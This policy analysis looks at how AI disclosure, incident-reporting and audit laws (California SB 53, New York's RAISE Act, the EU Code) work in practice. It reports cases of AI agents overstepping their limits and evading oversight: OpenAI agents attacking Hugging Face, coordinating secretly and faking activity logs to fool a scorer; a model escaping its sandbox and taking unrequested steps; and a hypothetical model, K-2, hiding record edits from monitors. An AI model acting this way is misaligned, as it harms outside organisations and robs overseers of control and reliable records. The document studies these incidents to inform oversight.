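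A precise statement about training data can help someone sue. If K-2's maker wrote that it had trained the model on a named collection of 200,000 pirated books, every author in the collection would have evidence for a copyright claim. Anthropic settled a copyright case over its use of books for $1.5 billion. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so it would take at least 600,000 violations to reach that amount. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally choose to break the disclosure law rather than expose itself to the larger claim. A vague statement is even more attractive, because it may satisfy both the company's copyright lawyers and the state.

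Developers also have reason to avoid detail because it could reveal trade secrets. How they choose, clean and mix data accounts for much of the difference between models, and a rival could save months of work by learning which sources were useful. Lobbyists raised this concern while AB 2013 was before the legislature, and lawmakers weakened the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary. They also allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range.

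### xAI's lawsuit

xAI still considered the law unconstitutional. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it asked a federal court in California to block it. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it develops its models. It argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounted to taking private property, that the law compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the requirements were too vague to follow.

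The published statements make xAI's trade secret argument harder to accept, since a competitor would learn nothing useful from OpenAI's sentence about "a variety of data sources". xAI could reply that OpenAI may not have complied, and that a court might later demand much more. That reply depends on xAI's argument that the law is vague, which seems stronger. The law gives developers little idea of how much detail is enough, so OpenAI can publish a few general sentences while xAI fears it must reveal its trade secrets.

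xAI also argued that the law did not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues don't endorse the lawsuit, but they consider this a real weakness in the law.

### Three gaps between disclosure and results

Shen and colleagues trace such weaknesses to three fallacies about disclosure. The first is assuming that a required disclosure serves the purpose lawmakers intended. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained on her novel learns nothing from the statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works. She needs a way to enter the title and get a yes or no answer, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU AI Act provides. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to let K-2 keep its records needs to know how often K-2 alters entries, which a summary of catastrophic risks under SB 53 may omit.

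Companies may disclose inaccurately even when the law requires disclosure. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model what went into it. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, which can also be inaccurate. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies later stopped checking random samples. Food labels have a standard format and exact numbers, which AI disclosures lack, but those numbers can still be wrong.

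Accurate information doesn't necessarily change what companies do. The mining and emissions laws did improve conduct, but investors and competitors could understand the figures and act on them. Few people seem likely to choose a different chatbot because a developer has disclosed that some of its data was synthetic.

### What Europe has put in public view

The EU also requires a public summary of training data, but developers must follow a common template, which the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The requirement has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The template asks large developers to list the top 10% of web domains by the volume of material taken from them. K-2's maker, which could satisfy California's law with the words "publicly available web pages", would have to name many of those sites under the EU template.

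A list of domains meets more of the tests of candor than the California statements do. It is specific, and a rival could not reuse it without changing much of the content. A newspaper that found its own site on the list could act on that. An individual author still could not tell from the list whether a developer used their work, because a large domain can hold millions of documents and the developer may have used only some of them.

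Some developers have published these summaries, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) applies a framework for judging their quality. The shared template makes such assessment much easier because a researcher can compare the same field across companies without searching for it in each document. The public record will remain incomplete until older models have to comply in August 2027.

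Developers send their most detailed safety disclosures in Europe, the Model Reports, to the AI Office, and the public can't see them. The Commission issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026, but the answers also go to officials. The EU regime may therefore be producing a good deal of candor, but public documents alone can't show whether it is.

### Why the law's effect is hard to isolate

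Even if developers had clearly become more candid since January 2026, it would be hard to attribute the change to SB 53, because more capable models give developers more bad news to report. A company that disclosed every dangerous result in both 2025 and 2026 would have published more alarming documents in 2026 even if it were no more honest.

Other events in 2026 also gave developers reasons to disclose more. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to explain itself whether or not any statute required a report. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to tell investors about its risks. Once its lawyers had cleared a finding for the prospectus, it would have been easier to include that finding in a system card.

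Habit explains much of the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card. CSIS found that states had copied existing practice into law. When that happens, a company can comply by carrying on as before, and its documents will look the same whether or not it cares about the law.

Some developers also changed their behavior before the law took effect. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute noted that five companies issued or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A comparison that uses December 2025 as its pre-law baseline would include these changes in the baseline and understate the law's effect.

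Researchers studying mines and carbon emissions dealt with such problems by comparing companies that had to report with companies that did not. A rough version of this comparison is possible with the Future of Life Institute's scores, which are on a scale of 0 to 4.3. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives scores from July 2025, about six months before SB 53 took effect. The two Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek, probably fall outside the law.

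| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The five American companies improved by an average of 0.03 points and the two Chinese ones by 0.18. Without xAI, the American average is also 0.18. The law made no visible difference to these scores, but the comparison is too crude to rule out an effect, because the institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers, graded much besides disclosure, and scored only two companies that the law doesn't cover. The result also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's score was higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, but its grade in the institute's table had fallen from a C+ in winter 2025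 to a C.

SB 53 was also only five months old when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and some developers had released few new models under it. By comparison, the study of British emissions reporting had five years of data after the law.

New York may soon provide a cleaner test. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require developers to describe their safety procedures "in detail" in their frameworks, but it uses California's undemanding language for the summaries of results in their transparency reports. If the same companies' frameworks become more specific in 2027 while their summaries stay as they are, stronger models, share listings and public scandals would be unlikely to explain the difference, because they affect both documents. California has yet to settle how much detail it wants. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the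 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed the question among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

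## Do incident-reporting rules bring out failures that companies would keep quiet?

A developer decides which tests to run before a release, so its system card can omit faults it never looked for. It has less control over incidents, because an accident can expose a fault that nobody tested for and may harm someone who has good reason to talk about it. SB 53 requires frontier developers, including the smaller ones, to report some of these accidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

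The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior

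Only the fourth kind can cover a failure that has hurt nobody. Suppose the company that developed K-2 uses it in its finance department, where K-2 alters a payment record to hide a mistake and then edits its activity log so that the monitoring software misses the change. K-2 has deceived its developer outside any test, but the company could still decide not to report it, arguing that a false payment record is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

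Lawmakers narrowed some of the definition's categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The act's whistleblower provisions still use a slightly wider version, in which the theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. That version helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

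A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may add what it learns later but doesn't have to. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for other violations.

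Members of the public can't obtain these reports through California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) noted that even those readers may get versions with trade secrets removed. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information. Anonymity is hard to provide with so few large developers. If only one reported an incident in a given year, the office could hardly describe it in useful detail without identifying the company.

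### Did the law cover the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

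The text of the act does not fully support either reason. The fourth category requires no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the exception for evaluations applies only to that category. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and somebody died, the developer would have to report the death.

The attack's consequences put it outside the first three categories, whether or not it took place during a test. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion. The act counts intangible property, so stolen data could in principle count toward that total, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

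The fourth category is a much closer call. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. The exception would apply only if OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, and KQED described the models as having been told to hack but to stay inside the test environment.

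A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April comes closer to what the exception describes. A researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then took further steps that the researcher hadn't asked for. A lawyer could still dispute whether the exception covers those steps.

The remaining question is whether the Hugging Face attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that its agents were only trying to do well on a test and caused limited damage. The opposing argument is that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company while hiding their activity show a loss of control that could be catastrophic with a different target. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has decided between them.

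The state has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its findings about the faked logs later that month, so he may not have had the best evidence for the fourth category. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED reached the same conclusion as the state, although the evaluation exception is a poor explanation for it.

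Whoever is right, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one doesn't, it sends nothing, and the office may never learn about that decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Shorter deadlines in New York and Europe

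New York's RAISE Act will use nearly the same four categories but a much shorter deadline. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

The second trigger may matter more than the number of hours. Suppose K-2's maker sees alarming log entries on 1 March, has good reason to believe by 3 March that an incident has occurred, and finishes its investigation on 20 March. New York would require a report by 6 March, but in California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it until 4 April.

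In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter (by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

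| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety agency | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
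| Explanation of causes | Not required | Regulator can add requirements | Root cause analysis |
| Yearly anonymized summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None required |

The Code's cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's life, so the Hugging Face attack seems to fit it without any argument about deaths or evaluations. OpenAI has signed the chapter, so if it learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, its first report was due by 25 July. That report would have gone to the AI Office, so the rule gives the public no way to check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

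Under the Code, a developer must eventually describe the chain of events, the victims, the model's outputs, the safeguards that failed and what it has done in response, so one plain sentence wouldn't satisfy this reporting duty either. For K-2's altered payment record, the developer would have to explain why the monitor missed the edited log, which is the part another developer could learn from.

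The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety frameworks. But near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The AI Office learns about them mainly as background to a serious incident, for instance when the developer finds a pattern of earlier failures connected to it. To prevent the first serious incident, the office would need to know about the pattern sooner.

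### How the failures of 2026 became public

The table's dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and those for Anthropic's breaches come from Anadolu Agency's July coverage. Where only the latest possible date is clear, the table gives that date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | What brought it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
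| Anthropic models breach three organizations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | The company |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unclear | September | The press |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, late July for OpenAI's role | The victim, then the company |
| An OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | By late July | By late July | Late July | The company |
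| Meta agents gain unauthorized access to outside systems | By early August | By early August | Days after OpenAI's announcement | The company |
| Google | No such incident disclosed by late July | | | |

None of these failures came to light because of a duty to report AI incidents. Anthropic had already announced its models' breaches when securities law led it to give investors more detail about them.

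OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of voluntary candor. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have risked Hugging Face or the police tracing more than 17,000 automated actions back to it. The GitHub incident is better evidence, since OpenAI announced it a day before admitting its role in the larger Hugging Face attack. But by then OpenAI may already have expected attention to its testing.

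The German website is more troubling. Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to it about four months after the event. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, which doesn't prove that it knew about this website. METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators OpenAI let in, could not determine whether it knew, because the company limited their work to 26 June through 13 July.

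Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents within days of OpenAI's admission. The news may have prompted them to search their own records. It may also have made disclosure easier, since a company stands out less when it is the second or third to confess. KQED had warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this for Meta. Google's row is blank, which could mean better containment, worse detection or a choice not to disclose. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

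The table can include only failures that became public. Five are known, but the total could be fifty, and nobody outside the companies can say which number is closer.

### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

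The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

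NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that would identify the people involved. The reporter gets back the part of the form that carries their name, with a time stamp as proof of filing. The FAA cannot use the report to punish them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty if the reporter:

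- filed within ten days
- broke the rule by accident
- was competent and qualified
- has had no violation in the previous five years

NASA publishes the anonymized accounts in a searchable database, sends warnings about urgent hazards to people who can fix them, and puts out a monthly newsletter. A pilot can read how someone at another airline misheard an altitude, in enough detail to avoid doing the same. The reports are voluntary and unverified, so they can't show how common a mistake is.

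Accidents follow different rules. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes findings that name the airline. The confidential system therefore encourages people to report close calls without letting an airline hide a crash.

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but gives developers little legal protection. The act doesn't stop the attorney general from suing over what a developer reports, and the office that receives the report can pass it on to other agencies. The EU Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which offers some reassurance but doesn't waive penalties. California also doesn't publish anything like NASA's accounts, and an engineer at a rival company would learn almost nothing from an official total of "two incidents involving deception".

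*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats such choices as connected. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to identify seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including who sends and receives reports, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. California's choices fit together badly if the goal is learning, because the state waits for severe harm and then shares very little about it.

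NASA's system would still be hard to adapt to companies. It can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but the handful of frontier developers would recognize one another from the description of a model. Waiving penalties for a company could also excuse carelessness that hurt somebody else. Both problems are smaller if the reporter is an engineer and the event is a near miss. An engineer who caught K-2 editing its log could tell a neutral body, which could warn other developers to check their own logs. If K-2 had altered a customer's accounts, the customer would have a strong claim to be told, and a public report would be more appropriate.

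### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI's August proposal to amend SB 53 would cover earlier failures than the current law does, because it would require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information.

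The word "could" broadens the definition to cover an attack that a developer stopped in time, but the rest of the definition is narrow. The Hugging Face attack fits it well. The GitHub post probably falls outside it, and the German website would count only if the agents could also have reached confidential information. K-2's altered payment record would not count, because no third party is involved.

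The proposal was also mainly about monitoring, and a company can monitor its models closely without telling anyone what it finds. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called for a rule more useful to the public, one forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI has since said that it expanded monitoring during training and evaluations that involve tools, without waiting for the law to require it.

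California's legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and SB 53's reporting rules have not changed since. In a September executive order, Newsom asked for ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters reported that the resulting recommendations, which he presented in November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise wrote in a November report that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

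The recommendations are not binding and need the Legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

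The wider definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack within 15 days, so a 48-hour deadline would not have applied either. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorized access by a model to an outside organization's systems, whether or not it happened during a test, would have applied to that attack and to the breaches at Anthropic and Meta.

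Such a rule would give developers new reasons for caution. The week Newsom presented the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A company that expects its report to become evidence may investigate less thoroughly or describe its findings as vaguely as the form allows. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring a root cause analysis, as the EU Code does, and by reducing penalties for developers that report promptly. They would also have to change the public records exemption if they wanted the state to tell Californians about the next attack instead of leaving that to the victim.

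## Does outside checking make mandated disclosures more truthful?

Under SB 53, developers describe their own tests, safeguards and accidents, and no official has a duty to check what they write. If outside verification isn't required, ARI expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI also cites Bommasani and colleagues' warning that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists, as tobacco companies did. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* gives SB 53 the second-lowest of four grades for accountability, partly because the law does not require independent audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them, according to Lawfare.

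Defenders of the law can answer that the attorney general, employees and researchers can all challenge what developers publish. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue for themselves.

Suppose that K-2, the invented model that altered records in 12% of bookkeeping tasks, has a dishonest maker that reports 4%. Any researcher with access to K-2 could expose the lie if the maker has published the tasks. Otherwise, exposing it would take an employee who knows the real figure and is willing to risk their career. The attorney general would have no reason to investigate until somebody complained. The defense of SB 53 therefore depends on penalties and occasional tips being enough to keep reports honest. The best evidence on whether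 they are enough comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The safeguards were respectable on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. The regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants studied had their utilities cut off at least once.

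Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audits were still unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800 to carry out. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years:

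1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits were called backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

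Each rule supports the others. A plant that can't choose its auditor can't pick a lenient one, but it could still offer a bribe, and backchecks make a bribe riskier to accept. If the colleges choose readings independently, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance that at least one will be remeasured.

Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old rules met the limit for airborne particles, but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backchecks. A reading in that range let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

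The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and each reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from better incentives, not just better auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on honesty, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

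The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, mandatory reports and a regulator that could shut off a factory's electricity, yet more than a quarter of the readings were falsely reassuring. This seriously weakens the view that penalties and occasional tips will keep AI developers honest. The comparison is limited because critics mainly accuse AI developers of being vague and leaving things out, not of inventing numbers. Gujarat's regulator also specified which pollutants to measure. SB 53 lets developers choose their tests, so a backcheck could correct false numbers in their reports but would not find tests they never mentioned.

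### A backcheck for K-2

In a similar system for AI, the state could choose an auditor at random and pay it from a fund to which all large developers contributed. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. If the first auditor reported that K-2 altered records in 4% of the 400 bookkeeping tasks, but the model's true rate was 12%, a second team rerunning all 400 would usually find a rate between 9% and 15%. The gap between the two results would be too large to attribute to chance.

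Rechecking a model would be easier in one respect than rechecking a factory, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a plant's pollution can change in the ten days that typically separated an audit from its backcheck. But the developer would have to give both teams the version that customers use, with the same hidden instructions and filters. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment for the day. Similarly, a developer that knew the test in advance could train K-2 to pass it.

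### Audits in law and audits by promise

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. According to the National Law Review, Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits and most of the act's other duties begin on 1 January 2028. Only a ban on false statements and a yearly statement of corporate details start in 2027. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public will get a redacted summary.

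The National Law Review's account describes no role for the state in choosing or paying the auditor. If developers hire their own auditors, Illinois will have the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, with even fewer potential clients for auditors. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants, so it might lose about 7% of its work by offending one. An AI auditor with five equally valuable clients would lose 20% of its income by offending one.

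California has so far worked on the supply of auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). As described there, neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or publish its findings. Recommendations Newsom presented in November would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment if the Legislature adopted them. In February, Senator Wiener had predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive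 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Gujarat's experience suggests that a registry won't achieve much by itself, since the state had certified its auditors for years. A registry would be more useful if California drew auditors from it by lot.

Federal commitments are weaker. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require independent audits nationwide.

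Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported in September. Embedded evaluators could see internal models and decisions that an annual auditor would learn about months later, if at all. But a company that volunteers this access also decides whom to admit, who pays them, what they may see and what they may publish, unless it gives up those powers in a contract. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much these terms matter.

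### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. On 26 August, they published a 91-page report and OpenAI published a 37-page one, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's report admitted that the company's monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also disclosed that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer on 17 July, three days before it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. But the report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, the messages the agents had left for one another, and any code. Hugging Face had published code in its own account.

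OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had "communicated through unauthorized channels". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those who joined realized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but believed it would help the group.

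The outsiders also corrected a common press account, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their activity logs and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. A company that believed the press account might guard the answers better, which would not have removed this motive.

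At least 7% of the logs that METR examined contained faked entries, which made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. Where agents gave a reason to tamper with the logs, the stated reason was always to trick the scorer, not to deceive humans. That slightly weakens the argument that OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53's category for deceptive models.

METR could also check some of what OpenAI gave it. OpenAI first provided about 285 logs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 logs, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a log. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check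 gives readers some assurance that OpenAI had not left out the worst agents.

The investigators learned much less about how OpenAI had behaved. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for when it discovered its responsibility, which is one of the most important facts for judging its candor.

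The access also fell short of what METR considers necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, the investigators had logs and interviews, but they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

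### Paying in access

METR took no fee from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the logs. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

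A nonprofit investigator can still depend on the company it investigates, because a company that dislikes a report can deny it future access. METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced its judgment when drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted developers to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents, either voluntarily or because the law requires it after serious incidents. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have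 to worry about being invited back.

| Check | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What does the checker examine? | Who gets the findings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Pollution | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A central pool | Pollution, with 20% of readings remeasured | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois, from 2028 | No state role described | No state role described | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The state; the public gets a redacted summary |
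| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | Agents' logs and messages, within OpenAI's dates | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |

### The limits of an audit

Qualified auditors are scarce. An early version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement to give what the California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. People with the necessary expertise also move between the companies and the institutions that oversee them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI. This shows how hard it would be to find an experienced auditor with no ties to any developer, though it doesn't mean that their work was biased.

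The amount of evidence is also a problem. METR's three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand enormous logs, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had lied. An auditor would be safer using another company's model, if the client allowed it to share the logs with that company.

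Giving auditors access also creates security risks. METR needed a version of Sol without its hacking filters, because the filters interfered with the analysis. Every auditor with such a model, or with details of an unreleased one, is another possible source of a leak. Having auditors work on the developer's premises reduces the risk, but it also gives the developer more control over what they see.

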